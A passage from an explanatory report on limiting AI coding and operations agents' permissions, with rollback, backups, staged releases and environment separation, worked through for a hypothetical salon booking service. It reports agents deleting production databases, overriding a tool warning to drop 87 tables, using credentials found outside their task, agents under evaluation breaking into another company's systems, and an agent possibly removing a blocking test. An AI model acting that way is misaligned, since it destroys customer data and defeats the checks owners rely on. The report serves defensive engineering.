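When the prompt also told the model to prefer the least privilege and to retry, that share reached 51.1%, the largest gain among the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, hardly ever chose a powerful tool, but without labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of tasks, because it usually stopped and reported the errors. Both studies used models that are now several versions old, and the second didn't test leases or a budget that could run out.

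Models can also be trained to use less access. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) rewarded a small model for completing tasks without using more access than they required. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that succeeded but used excess access fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On the tasks from Yang and colleagues, the trained model was no better than the original unless its prompt mentioned privilege. Tu and Tu recommend such training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes.

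### Who sets the limits

Three parties share the work of limiting an agent's permissions. The agent's developer decides which actions it can never take and builds in checks that run before each tool call. The company that deploys the agent decides which permissions its tasks need and which actions require fresh approval, and makes sure the agent doesn't have full control of the computer it runs on. The cloud platform provides isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks. Whoever controls the product the agent runs in can best enforce that isolation.

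Cursor and PocketOS, as well as Railway, could have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. Cursor could have kept the agent out of files unrelated to its task, and PocketOS could have removed the token from the disk. A business with five staff depends heavily on Cursor's and Railway's default settings, because it may have nobody with the time or knowledge to change them.

### What narrow permissions cost

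Someone has to work out which permissions each agent needs, and researchers mostly assume that this person gets it right. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviewed papers on enforcing permissions and found none that studied people under time pressure who grant too much access "because narrower scoping is more work". PocketOS's token may have been given too much access for this reason.

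Restrictions also make agents less effective. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested twelve combinations of model and harness on command-line tasks under three levels of restriction. At the strictest level, every combination completed fewer tasks and cost more to run, with completion rates falling by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rising by up to 167.3%. The agents rarely gave up early. They usually kept working until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, so a company may pay for a long search when the agent only needed one more permission.

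In the paper, checking whether the tasks' standard solutions still worked under the restrictions made it possible to predict which tasks would suffer. The booking service could make a similar check by running its usual tests and migrations with the agent's new credential before any agent uses it.

Users are also tempted to widen an agent's access when a missing permission blocks its task. Many have already switched off approval prompts, and a developer who has to add permissions ten times a day may soon grant everything permanently. Leases help because a permission added in a hurry expires after an hour. Under the elastic design, the owner also receives a proposal to add a permission to the baseline if the agent keeps borrowing it, and to remove one it never uses.

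None of these studies compared data losses at companies with narrow and broad permissions, so the size of the benefit in practice is unknown. The inconvenience is clearer and varies a lot between limits. A separate password for staging takes little time to set up and rarely blocks development work, because that work seldom needs access to production. Permissions computed for each task would interrupt the booking service's staff far more often, and in staging they would mostly protect made-up appointments.

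## Rollback, backups and actions that cannot be undone

Even an agent with narrow permissions can misuse the access its task requires, so a company also needs ways to undo mistakes. These safeguards lower q, the share of irreversible actions in the formula for expected harm, because a deletion that someone can undo no longer counts as irreversible. They also reduce the average loss when a mistake gets through.

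### Three kinds of action

An action is restorable if the company can return the system to its exact earlier state. For example, if an agent breaks the booking page with a bad edit, a developer can restore the previous version from version control.

Other actions leave a permanent trace, but a second action can correct them. If the agent charges a salon twice, a refund returns the extra money, although the charge and the refund both stay on the salon's statement and the payment company may keep its fee. Engineers call this kind of correction a compensating action.

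Rollback and backups cannot undo every action an agent takes. Nobody can unsend an email to 200 salons. If an agent publishes customers' phone numbers, the company can take the page down, but strangers may already have copied the numbers.

One job can include all three kinds. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. It can release a refundable hold on a flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't take back the confirmation email.

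Whether an action can be undone often depends on what the company has prepared. A deleted table can be restored only if a recent copy exists. Even version control can lose work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewriting a project's history discards any work that no branch refers to. In one of the paper's test tasks, an agent has to remove leaked passwords from a repository's history and also rescue colleagues' work from deleted branches. If it removes the passwords first, it destroys that work.

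### How the mechanisms work

**Version control** keeps the state of a project's files at each commit. A developer can undo a bad commit by adding a new one that reverses its changes and leaves later work in place. This restores only files in the repository, so reverting the code of the double-booking fix would not bring back appointments that its migration had deleted.

A **database transaction** groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. For example, an agent removing duplicate appointments can open a transaction, delete the rows and check how many it deleted. If it expected to delete 12 rows but deleted 4,000, it can roll back the transaction to restore the table. It can't do this after committing the transaction. Many database tools commit every command immediately unless the user opens a transaction first.

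A **snapshot** records the state of a disk or database at one moment. Many systems make one almost instantly by keeping the old blocks of data and writing later changes elsewhere. Such a snapshot depends on the original disk, so the company also needs a copy on separate storage.

**Recovery to a chosen moment** requires a full backup and a log of every change made since. The database loads the backup onto a new server and replays the log, stopping just before the mistake. This requires knowing when the mistake happened, which is one reason to log each command an agent runs.

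**Soft delete** works by hiding the data and starting a timer. The service erases the data only when the timer runs out.

**Deletion protection** is a cloud service setting that prevents a resource from being deleted until someone turns the setting off. Deleting the resource by accident then takes two steps instead of one, but an agent with permission to change the setting can take both.

**Staged database changes** let a company return to its old code at almost any point. Suppose the booking service wants to rename the `phone` column in production. Doing this with one command would break the running code, and rolling back the code wouldn't help, because the older version needs the old name too. A safer sequence is:

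1. Add an empty `customer_phone` column and leave `phone` alone.
2. Deploy code that writes each new number to both columns but still reads `phone`.
3. Copy the existing numbers into the new column.
4. Deploy code that reads `customer_phone` and still writes to both.
5. After a week or two without trouble, stop writing to `phone`, and later delete it.

The previous version of the code still works with the database through the first four steps. Only the final deletion destroys anything, so the company could let an agent do the other steps and leave the deletion to a person.

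### Acceptable data loss and recovery time

A company has to decide how much recent data it is willing to lose and how long it is willing to be down. Engineers call these limits the recovery point objective and the recovery time objective, and measure both in time.

Suppose the booking service makes its nightly backup at 3 a.m. and an agent deletes the production database at 9 p.m. Restoring the backup won't recover the last 18 hours of bookings. If each of the 200 salons took 15 bookings in that time, 3,000 appointments are missing. If the restore takes two hours, the service is also down until 11 p.m.

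A backup stored on the same volume as the data gives no protection if that volume is deleted, because the same request removes both. The table compares this arrangement with others for the same deletion.

| What the company has | Bookings lost |
|---|---|
| A nightly backup on the deleted volume | All of them |
| A nightly backup stored elsewhere | 18 hours' worth |
| Hourly backups stored elsewhere | Up to an hour's worth |
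| A nightly backup and a continuous log of changes, both stored elsewhere | Seconds' or minutes' worth |
| Soft delete for the whole volume | None, if someone cancels in time |

Smaller deletions can go unnoticed until after the next backup. Suppose the agent deletes only one salon's appointments at 9 p.m. and nobody notices until morning. The 3 a.m. backup runs normally and copies a database that no longer contains them. If the company keeps only its newest backup, it has replaced the good copy with a bad one, so it should keep backups from at least several days.

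### What Railway and Grigorev changed

After the deletion at PocketOS, Railway extended the 48-hour deletion delay on its website to all deletions made through its API, Abdelwahab writes. It now also delays the deletion of backups.

Soft delete doesn't make every action reversible, although Abdelwahab describes that as Railway's philosophy. It doesn't cover tables that an agent empties inside a volume, and the 48-hour delay can run out before anyone notices a deletion. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday, the delay ends on Sunday afternoon. Customers would complain about a broken booking page long before then, but a missing archive of old invoices might go unnoticed.

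Railway also lets customers stage changes to a project. It collects the changes in a list that a person can review, and they take effect only when someone deploys them. This helps only if the agent's request goes through staging, and the request at PocketOS did not.

Grigorev began adding safeguards to his course platform while AWS was still trying to restore his data. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he says he had not expected the snapshots to disappear with the database. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, including some in S3, AWS's file storage. He turned on versioning for those files, so S3 keeps the earlier copies when someone deletes or overwrites them. He also moved Terraform's state file to S3, so that changing computers can't leave Terraform with an empty list of resources again.

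He enabled deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He acknowledges that someone can still switch it off from the command line, but values the extra friction.

Grigorev's most useful addition may be a nightly restore test. AWS makes its automatic backup at 2 a.m., and about an hour later a program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program counts the rows in one table to check that the database works. It then stops the new database without deleting it, so he pays only for storage, and removes the previous day's copy.

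If production fails, he can start the newest copy and send students there. Recovery would be quick, but the students would lose anything they had submitted since 2 a.m. The row count is also a weak test, because a database with half its rows missing could pass. Comparing the count with the previous day's would catch more. Even so, a test like this would have shown GitLab before 2017 that its daily backups were failing.

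In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev describes a nightly job that exports the latest backup to S3 as files independent of the database. He had also moved his new project into a separate Terraform setup but kept one AWS account, because he works alone and didn't want the extra administration. An agent with a credential for the whole account could still reach both the database and the exported files. Grigorev accepts that trade-off, which is defensible for a one-person project.

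### Agents that undo failed attempts

Repairing a live system often takes several attempts, and each failed attempt can make the next one harder. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, an operations system that undoes a failed repair before trying another.

Before STRATUS changes a resource, it saves the resource's current state and adds the command to a stack. After each attempt, which may contain at most 20 commands, it calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score is higher than before the attempt, a separate program uses the stack to restore the saved states, from newest to oldest. STRATUS rejects commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

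The researchers tested three versions, all using GPT-4o, on 13 simulated cloud failures. The last column divides the total cost by the number of failures repaired.

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time per failure | Average cost per failure | Cost per successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 13.5 minutes | $0.88 | $1.27 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 20.4 minutes | $0.93 | $4.03 |
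| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 1.2 minutes | $0.16 | $1.06 |

Retrying helped little unless the system first undid the previous attempt. Undoing it also saved time and money compared with retrying from a damaged state, though using the maximum of nine retries could mean a long outage.

Thirteen failures is a small test, and GPT-4o is far weaker than current models, which need fewer attempts and so have less to undo. Eight successes in a second test suite also depended on the simulation, because STRATUS restarted components one by one and the simulated faults did not survive a restart. The severity score also doesn't measure lost data directly. If no alert tracks the number of appointments, a repair that deleted half of them could lower the score, and STRATUS would keep the repair.

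AgentRewind applies a similar idea to files. It saves the working folder and the agent's conversation each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can restore both the folder and the conversation to an earlier point and carry back a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 87.8% of the time with AgentRewind, compared with 78.0% when it restarted from the beginning with notes on its failures and 62.2% when it had to continue from its current state.

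Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs and continued each one twice from the same state. The agent rescued 15 of them with AgentRewind and 4 without it. In another test, they returned the conversation to an earlier point but left the changed files in place. The success rate on the 82 tasks fell to 43.9%, well below the rate with no rewinding, probably because the agent was working from a history that no longer matched its files.

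After each submission, the test showed these agents which requirement they had failed, and they may not get that feedback at work. Without it, an agent that deletes the wrong appointments may have no sign that it should roll back. AgentRewind also restores only the files in the agent's working folder and can't undo a network request or a change in an outside service.

### Undoing changes to a database

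*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends undo to a database outside the agent's sandbox. A program called a proxy sits between the agent and the database. When the agent asks to change some rows, the proxy saves their current contents, makes the change and records the affected rows, all in one transaction. To undo the change later, the proxy restores the saved contents and deletes any rows the agent added. It refuses any request for which it can't prepare an undo.

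Planarian also takes snapshots of the sandbox's files and running programs between tool calls, and records how far the agent had got in its series of database requests. A rollback reverses the database changes made after the snapshot, newest first, and then restores the sandbox, so the agent's report on its work still agrees with the database. On 50 database tasks, all this added 3% to the total time. The test replayed recorded requests, so it measured the time added by making undo possible, not how often an agent would undo the right thing.

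Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime, which is rarely true in production. For example, the agent might move an appointment from ten o'clock to eleven, and the customer might then move it to three. If the company undoes the agent's work, the proxy restores the row to ten o'clock and erases the customer's change. For the booking service, Planarian would be safer in staging, where no customers are making changes.

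When several agents work on the same systems, undoing one agent's work must not erase another's. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving every task an identifier that goes with it to each file system, database and web service it touches. The company could then find everything the task had changed. But these systems record versions in different ways, if at all, and the paper leaves open how to reconcile those records.

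### Holding back what cannot be recalled

Since nobody can undo a sent email, a company can delay sending it until the rest of the job has succeeded. Atomix holds irreversible actions in a queue and notifies the agent that they are waiting. If an earlier step fails, Atomix discards them.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have been sent, because the job failed or was cancelled. Atomix sent none of them. A system that relied only on compensating actions sent 400, and one with no protection sent all 500. In a matching test, every system delivered all 500 valid emails. But the protection depends on someone labelling each tool correctly. When the researchers labelled email as a reversible action, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 emails it should have blocked.

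Delay also lets a company see how large a change is before it happens. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent's file changes in a separate copy and holds its messages and service requests until the whole task has passed a set of checks. In one test, it blocked a clean-up command that would have deleted more files than the limit allowed, even though they were all in a permitted folder. A similar limit might have stopped the agent that followed Windows junctions into 48,000 live files.

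In five scripted failures, Cordon's typical rollback took about four milliseconds, and work could resume afterwards in all 15 checks. This speed applies only to changes that Cordon is still holding. It can't retract a message it has already sent, but it can record that the message went out for whoever has to deal with the consequences.

### When a retry repeats the action

An agent may also repeat an action because it doesn't know that the first attempt worked. Suppose it asks a payment company to charge a salon, and the charge goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and sends the request again, so the salon pays twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) explains that telling an agent to reflect and try again helps when its plan was wrong, but not when the plan has already succeeded.

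*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents fail or repeat an action when they don't receive confirmation of a change. The main test used two small open models and 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database's structure. Without faults, the models succeeded in 83.5% of runs. The researchers then repeated each run but dropped the confirmation of one change that had gone through. Of the runs that had succeeded before, 46.7% succeeded again. With simple retries, 53% of all runs duplicated an action.

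More capable models did no better. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in only 21% to 22% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Recovery improved when the researchers changed the services the models called. In all 12 workflows, an agent could now attach a unique key to each request, and the service would ignore a second request with a key it had already processed. The two models then recovered in 97% of runs and duplicated nothing.

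Keys don't repair a change that stops halfway. In four workflows that the researchers interrupted partway through, retrying never led to a full recovery, with or without keys. Checking the system's state before retrying raised the recovery rate to 26%, but all the recoveries came from one workflow where the agent could see what the first attempt had completed. In such cases, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not run, if repeating it changes nothing, or if the service discards duplicates.

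The booking service could apply this rule by choosing a payment company that accepts such keys and having its agent check for an existing charge before it sends another.

### What a restored copy does not bring back

Restoring data doesn't recover lost sales. If a salon's booking page is down from 9 p.m. to 11 p.m., customers who wanted an appointment may have booked with another salon. The backup contains no record of them because they never made a booking.

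A restore can also destroy newer data. Suppose an agent deletes 40 appointments at 9 p.m. and the company finds out at noon the next day. Restoring the whole database to its state just before 9 p.m. would erase every booking made since. The company should instead restore the backup to a second database and copy only the 40 missing rows into production.

Even that may cause conflicts, because the 40 slots looked free after the deletion and other customers may have taken some of them. Copying the old appointments back would recreate the double bookings that the agent originally had to fix, or fail if the database now forbids them. A person would have to call the customers and decide who keeps each slot, and the later someone notices the deletion, the more calls there are to make.

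Backups protect a company only from agents that can't delete them. Even a copy in another building doesn't help if an agent can erase it with a credential found on a developer's laptop. The booking service could send its backups to a separate account and give the nightly job permission to add files but not to remove or overwrite them. Some storage services can also lock a file until a set date, so that even an administrator can't delete it earlier. Until that date, the company must keep paying to store the file and can't erase a customer's details from it on request.

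Undoing an action requires permissions, which short-lived credentials can take away too soon. If an agent's access expires after an hour and someone discovers its mistake after two, the agent can no longer reverse the change. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information over long periods, found no test that covers this situation. Few of the systems it reviewed could roll back at all, and researchers had not measured how much data would be lost in a recovery or how long it would take. The booking service would have to test its own recovery by deleting a copy of its database and timing how long its staff take to restore it.

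## Keeping development apart from production

A company has less to restore if an agent makes its mistakes in a copy of the system that no customer uses. Security standards called for separate environments before coding agents were common, and some vendors have since changed their products to enforce the separation. Most of the evidence comes from documents. Standards set out what certain organisations have to do, announcements describe what vendors intend, and default settings determine what happens unless somebody changes them.

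### What the standards require

ISO/IEC 27001 is a voluntary international standard for managing information security, though customers often expect their suppliers to be certified. Under the standard, development, testing and production environments "shall be separated and secured", as quoted in Cloudaware's *8.31 Separation of development, test and production environments*. A certified company can leave this rule out if it can justify doing so.

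A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives advice on following the rule. India adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022). The standard advises labelling each environment in menus, trying changes in staging first and setting rules for moving software into production. It also recommends separation of duties, meaning here that no single person should be able to change both development and production without prior review and approval. Because the wording refers to a person, a company could follow it literally and still let one agent change both without review. An auditor might well treat the agent's access as belonging to the employee who started it, but the text is unclear on this.

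Companies that handle payment cards have a stricter rule. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) applies to any organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data, or could affect its security. Card brands and the banks that handle merchants' payments decide who must comply. The standard requires access controls that enforce the separation between development and production, and assessors check the network configuration and access settings as well as the written policy. Only reviewed and approved changes may go into production. Test environments may contain live card numbers only if they have the same protection as production.

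PCI DSS also allows for small teams. A developer who is also an administrator can use a powerful account in development and a separate, ordinary one in production, if additional procedures keep people accountable. The booking service leaves card payments to a payment company, so many of the standard's requirements wouldn't apply to it, but it could copy this arrangement at little cost.

US federal agencies follow NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the government's standards institute that other organisations may also use. Its rule on least privilege covers "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)", which describes a coding agent fairly well, but its rule on separation of duties refers only to individuals. The catalogue also offers two-person approval for changes, and each organisation chooses which parts of its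 systems need it.

A separate test environment is an optional addition to NIST's basic rule on assessing changes. Cloudaware's *CM-4(1) Separate Test Environments (H)* lists it among the high-security controls of FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use. NIST's catalogue may therefore not require one for a federal agency's less sensitive systems. A minor update in August 2025 did not change these rules.

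All three standards predate the spread of agents with access to production. Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* reports that PCI DSS 4.0.1 was still the current version in mid-2026, when the council invited comments on it. The payments developer Revilla observes that the standard contains nothing about agents that query databases or push code.

The standards set requirements but don't show whether companies meet them. Even a certificate shows only that an auditor was satisfied with the evidence examined at the time, and a developer could save the production password on a laptop the following week.

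### Official guidance on agents

The PCI Security Standards Council has since addressed agents in its *AI Principles*, published in September 2025, which begin by saying that using AI doesn't remove any existing requirement. AI systems may write, test and deploy software, but a person should oversee the whole process. The systems should have their own credentials, which the company can revoke, and should not give management-level approvals. The council accepts that an agent may act without prior approval in one situation, an attack in progress, when it might isolate a machine or slow network traffic.

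Common practice may already fall short of this advice. At the customer-support company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests no longer had a human reviewer. If a merge there starts deployment automatically, some changes may reach customers without anyone reading them, although a person presumably asked for the work.

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (CISA, 2026). It recommends that organisations never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and that they use agents only for low-risk tasks. Until security practices mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

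The agencies' advice is not binding, and the American NSA said it focuses on critical infrastructure and defence, according to TechInformed. Still, it would be hard for a company to argue that letting an agent restart its live service without being asked is a low-risk task.

NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes plans for more detailed guidance, which would adapt the agency's catalogue to several uses of AI, including single agents and teams of agents. In early 2026 NIST was collecting comments on an outline for a different use, predictive AI. NIST says organisations will be free to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

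A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists ten principles for agents, including least privilege, validated deployment and human oversight. It draws on practices reported by leading developers, which by its account vary considerably in maturity.

### Environments that are separate only in name

Even if the booking service gave its databases clear names, an agent could still reach production from a developer's laptop. Many projects keep a database's address and password in a settings file called `.env`. Any program that reads the file connects to the database listed there, even if the developer believes they are working in development.

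Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes a case in which one such file pointed at production. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database tools for developers. Someone had asked an agent to change one field in a database's structure. A warning blocked the agent's command, but the error messages in tools of this kind often name the option that overrides the warning. The agent overrode it, and the tool dropped 87 tables without checking which environment it was connected to.

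Madden blames such accidents on tools rather than agents. He is promoting a new version of Prisma, but he also admits that older versions suggested a command that wipes the whole database, and a vendor would have little reason to invent that. His explanation leaves out the password. If the settings file had held only the password for a test database, the agent could have overridden the same warning without touching customer data.

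*How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, Wisp's account on its company blog, traces another loss to a stray `.env` file on a developer's machine. The agent picked up production credentials from the file, and its notes showed that it mistook its command for a read-only one. PocketOS lost its database in a similar way, through a token in a file unrelated to the task.

Shared infrastructure files can also link two environments, as they linked Grigorev's two websites. If the booking service managed staging and production with one Terraform configuration and one state file, an agent that ran `terraform destroy` to remove an old test system could delete the salons' real database too. Separate state files prevent that, and separate cloud accounts limit the damage if someone uses the wrong file.

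The boundary also has to protect outside systems from the agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### What vendors have changed

After its agent deleted Lemkin's data in July 2025, Replit promised to separate development and production databases automatically. This separation would have prevented the deletion if the agent had held only the development password. It would offer less protection if the agent could read the production password elsewhere in the project or deploy a destructive change to production.

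Prisma changed a default the following month. *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* explains that its tool now detects when one of several popular agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, is running it, and requires explicit confirmation before resetting a database. This safeguard has been released, but it depends on recognising both the agent and the dangerous command. The agent that emptied a live database in July 2026 used a different Prisma command, `migrate diff`.

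Prisma 8 has neither the reset command nor the disposable "shadow" database. It also stores a marker in each database that records the version of its structure, and it runs a migration only if the database is at the version the migration was written for. This check won't always stop a migration when the settings file points at the wrong database, although Madden writes that it will. Before the booking service tests a change, staging and production will normally have the same structure and therefore the same version, so a migration meant for staging would pass the check in production.

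**A database for each task.** If several agents share one staging database, they can spoil each other's tests. One might rename the `phone` column while another is testing text reminders that use it. Prisma (2025) offers a command that creates a temporary database and can return its address in a form that other programs can read. A company could use a program to create a database before each task, fill it with made-up appointments, give the agent only that address and delete the database afterwards. A mistaken deletion would then set the work back only a few minutes. Prisma's command shows that such databases are available, but it isn't evidence that most developers use them.

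**Coding agents on branches.** An agent that can only return a draft pull request, like GitHub's Copilot, doesn't send its work straight to customers. But the automated checks on a branch run the agent's code, and if those checks have access to the production password, the code can use it before anyone approves the merge. GitHub guards against this by requiring approval before the checks run, unless an administrator has switched that requirement off.

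Abdelwahab writes that Railway lets administrators mark an environment as restricted. Other team members can still see that it exists and deploy to it by pushing code, but they can't read its settings, logs or passwords. An agent using an ordinary member's account would have the same limits. It could still break the live service with a bad push, so the company also has to control who can merge code. The restrictions also wouldn't stop an agent that finds an administrator's token.

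Operations agents need to see production to be useful, and vendors generally let them read more than they can change. Railway's own agent, for example, prepares destructive changes for a user to review before deployment. AWS's agent also waits for approval, as does Azure's in Review mode. But Azure starts new incident response plans in Autonomous mode, so a company that relies on Review mode has to check each new plan.

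### An arrangement for the booking service

The booking service can combine these measures without buying much new software. It needs a separate cloud account for production, so that no credential from development or staging works there.

| | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Made-up appointments, in a new database for each task | Made-up appointments, including awkward cases | Real appointments |
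| What an agent can do | Change anything | Run tests and read the results | Read error counts and logs without customers' details |
| Who or what makes changes | The agent or a developer | The deployment program, after automated tests pass | The deployment program, after a colleague approves |

The deployment program is the only regular user of a credential that can change production. An agent can propose a change, but it can't deploy one or approve its own. The work then goes through five steps:

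1. The agent edits the code on a branch and tests it against its own database.
2. It opens a pull request, and automated checks run without any production credentials.
3. An employee who didn't request the work reviews the change, using an account that no agent can use.
4. The deployment program puts the approved version into staging and tests it again.
5. The program releases the same version to a few salons in production, then to the rest.

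The third step achieves the purpose of separation of duties, as does the peer review Amazon introduced for production access. In a company with five employees, the reviewer may sometimes know little about the code. A second agent can point out risky lines, but it should not replace the employee's approval.

The reviewer should check changes to the deployment program's files especially carefully. These files are often in the same repository as the rest of the code, so an agent trying to make a failing release succeed could propose removing the test that blocks it. The company can require the owner's approval for any edit to them.

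Under Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, a controlled release to a small group of pilot users counts as a form of testing. The company also needs a stop condition, a measured limit at which the deployment program automatically restores the old version.

Suppose each salon's customers make 20 booking attempts a day, and 1% normally fail. The company releases a new version to ten salons, where about two of the 200 daily attempts would normally fail. It sets the program to return to the old version at the seventh failure in a day. A new version that worked as well as the old one would trigger this by chance on fewer than one day in 200.

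If the new version loses one booking in ten, it will reach seven failures within a few hours, and the program will undo the release. Without the gradual release, the same fault would lose about 400 bookings a day across all 200 salons.

Small faults are much harder to catch. If the new version only doubles the failure rate to 2%, it has about an 11% chance of reaching the limit on a given day. Releasing it to 50 salons next, with a limit of 19 failures, raises the chance to about 60%. The company should therefore widen the release in stages and not treat one day below the limit at ten salons as proof that the code is sound.

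The measure also has to detect the fault. An agent's edit might drop a booking while the page still shows the customer a confirmation. Counting error messages would miss this failure, so the program should compare the bookings that customers submitted with the appointments in the database.

Gradual release gives little protection against a bad migration. All 200 salons share one production database, so deleting a column removes it for all of them at once. The company needs to make structural changes to the database in stages and have a recent backup that it knows how to restore.

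### The cost to a small firm

Separate environments take money and time. The booking service has to pay for a staging server, keep it up to date and wait for reviews. Madden acknowledges that many developers give their agents the production password, especially on small projects, because it is convenient.

Separate passwords take almost no effort, while separate cloud accounts take longer to set up but need little attention afterwards. Reviewing every change takes staff time, so a small firm might require review for code that affects bookings or payments and rely on tests for changes to the wording of a help page.

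Suppose the separate environments cost the booking service $100 a month, and losing its production data would cost $500,000. The environments pay for themselves if they lower the chance of such a loss by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Nobody has measured the reduction, but it could easily be that large for a company whose agents now hold the production password. The owner of a hobby project with a good backup and no paying customers may reasonably decide not to spend the money.

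### Unrealistic test data

Made-up data can hide the faults that testing should find, which is why the double-booking migration passed in staging and failed in production. Bureau of Indian Standards guidance recommends a test environment that matches production as closely as possible, but advises against copying sensitive information into it unless the test environment has equivalent protection.

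NIST's catalogue permits live data in test environments if the organisation approves its use and protects the environment at the same level as the data, according to Cloudaware's *SA-3(2) System Development Life Cycle*. Live data would be a poor choice for an agent's workspace, because the agent would need the same restrictions there as in production.

The booking service could instead use made-up records with the same problems as its real ones. A program in the production account could count duplicate appointments, missing phone numbers and names with unusual characters, and a second program could then generate records with these problems in the same proportions. This reproduces only the problems that somebody thought to count, so some surprises will remain.

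Prisma has promised a way to find more of them. Madden wrote in July 2026 that a forthcoming service would copy a production database, test a migration on that isolated copy and report the result. Neither the developer nor the agent would need a password that allows changes to production. The test would have revealed the duplicates in the double-booking case before the fix was released. But the report could also expose production data, because a database's error message can include the contents of the rows that caused the error.

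Even a faithful copy of production leaves some things untested. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Can PCI DSS compliance be determined by testing only pre-production environments* rejects assessments based only on test environments, because assessors can't perform many of their tests there. Heavy traffic and customers' unexpected habits are also hard to imitate, which is a good reason to release changes gradually.

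### Repairs that need live access

Some faults occur only in production, and an engineer can't always repair them through a pull request. If the live database has run out of connections, the salons can't take bookings, and waiting for a code review prolongs the outage. This is the strongest objection to strict separation, but it applies more to fixing faults than to finding them. An agent can often diagnose the problem from logs and measurements, then recommend the exact command for an engineer to run.

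Live access is also particularly dangerous during a repair, because the system is already behaving oddly and people are in a hurry. *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a user who asked an agent in Google's Antigravity to look into an administrator's login problem in a live test version of an app. When the agent's command failed to connect, the user stopped it, then found the whole database empty. The agent later wrote that it had deleted the data while trying to reset a password. The user had only a few active clients and had to recover their information by hand. Whatever caused the deletion, the task didn't require permission to delete every table.

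For emergencies, the booking service can keep a separate account that a person has to unlock and that locks automatically after an hour. ISO/IEC 27002 allows for such exceptional access and suggests detailed logs and live monitoring. The agent proposes commands, one employee runs them, and a second employee watches if one is available. GitLab's accident in 2017 shows why it is useful to have a second person watching even when no agent has access.

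Waiting for a person to approve a repair could prolong an outage at three in the morning. The company could approve a few repairs in advance, such as restarting the booking page or returning to the previous version of the code. The PCI Security Standards Council similarly says that a person may approve each software patch or give a general approval, depending on the risk. The agent's credential should then permit only the pre-approved repairs. A mistaken restart might interrupt bookings for a minute, but if the credential also allowed database changes, the agent could turn a short outage into lost appointments.
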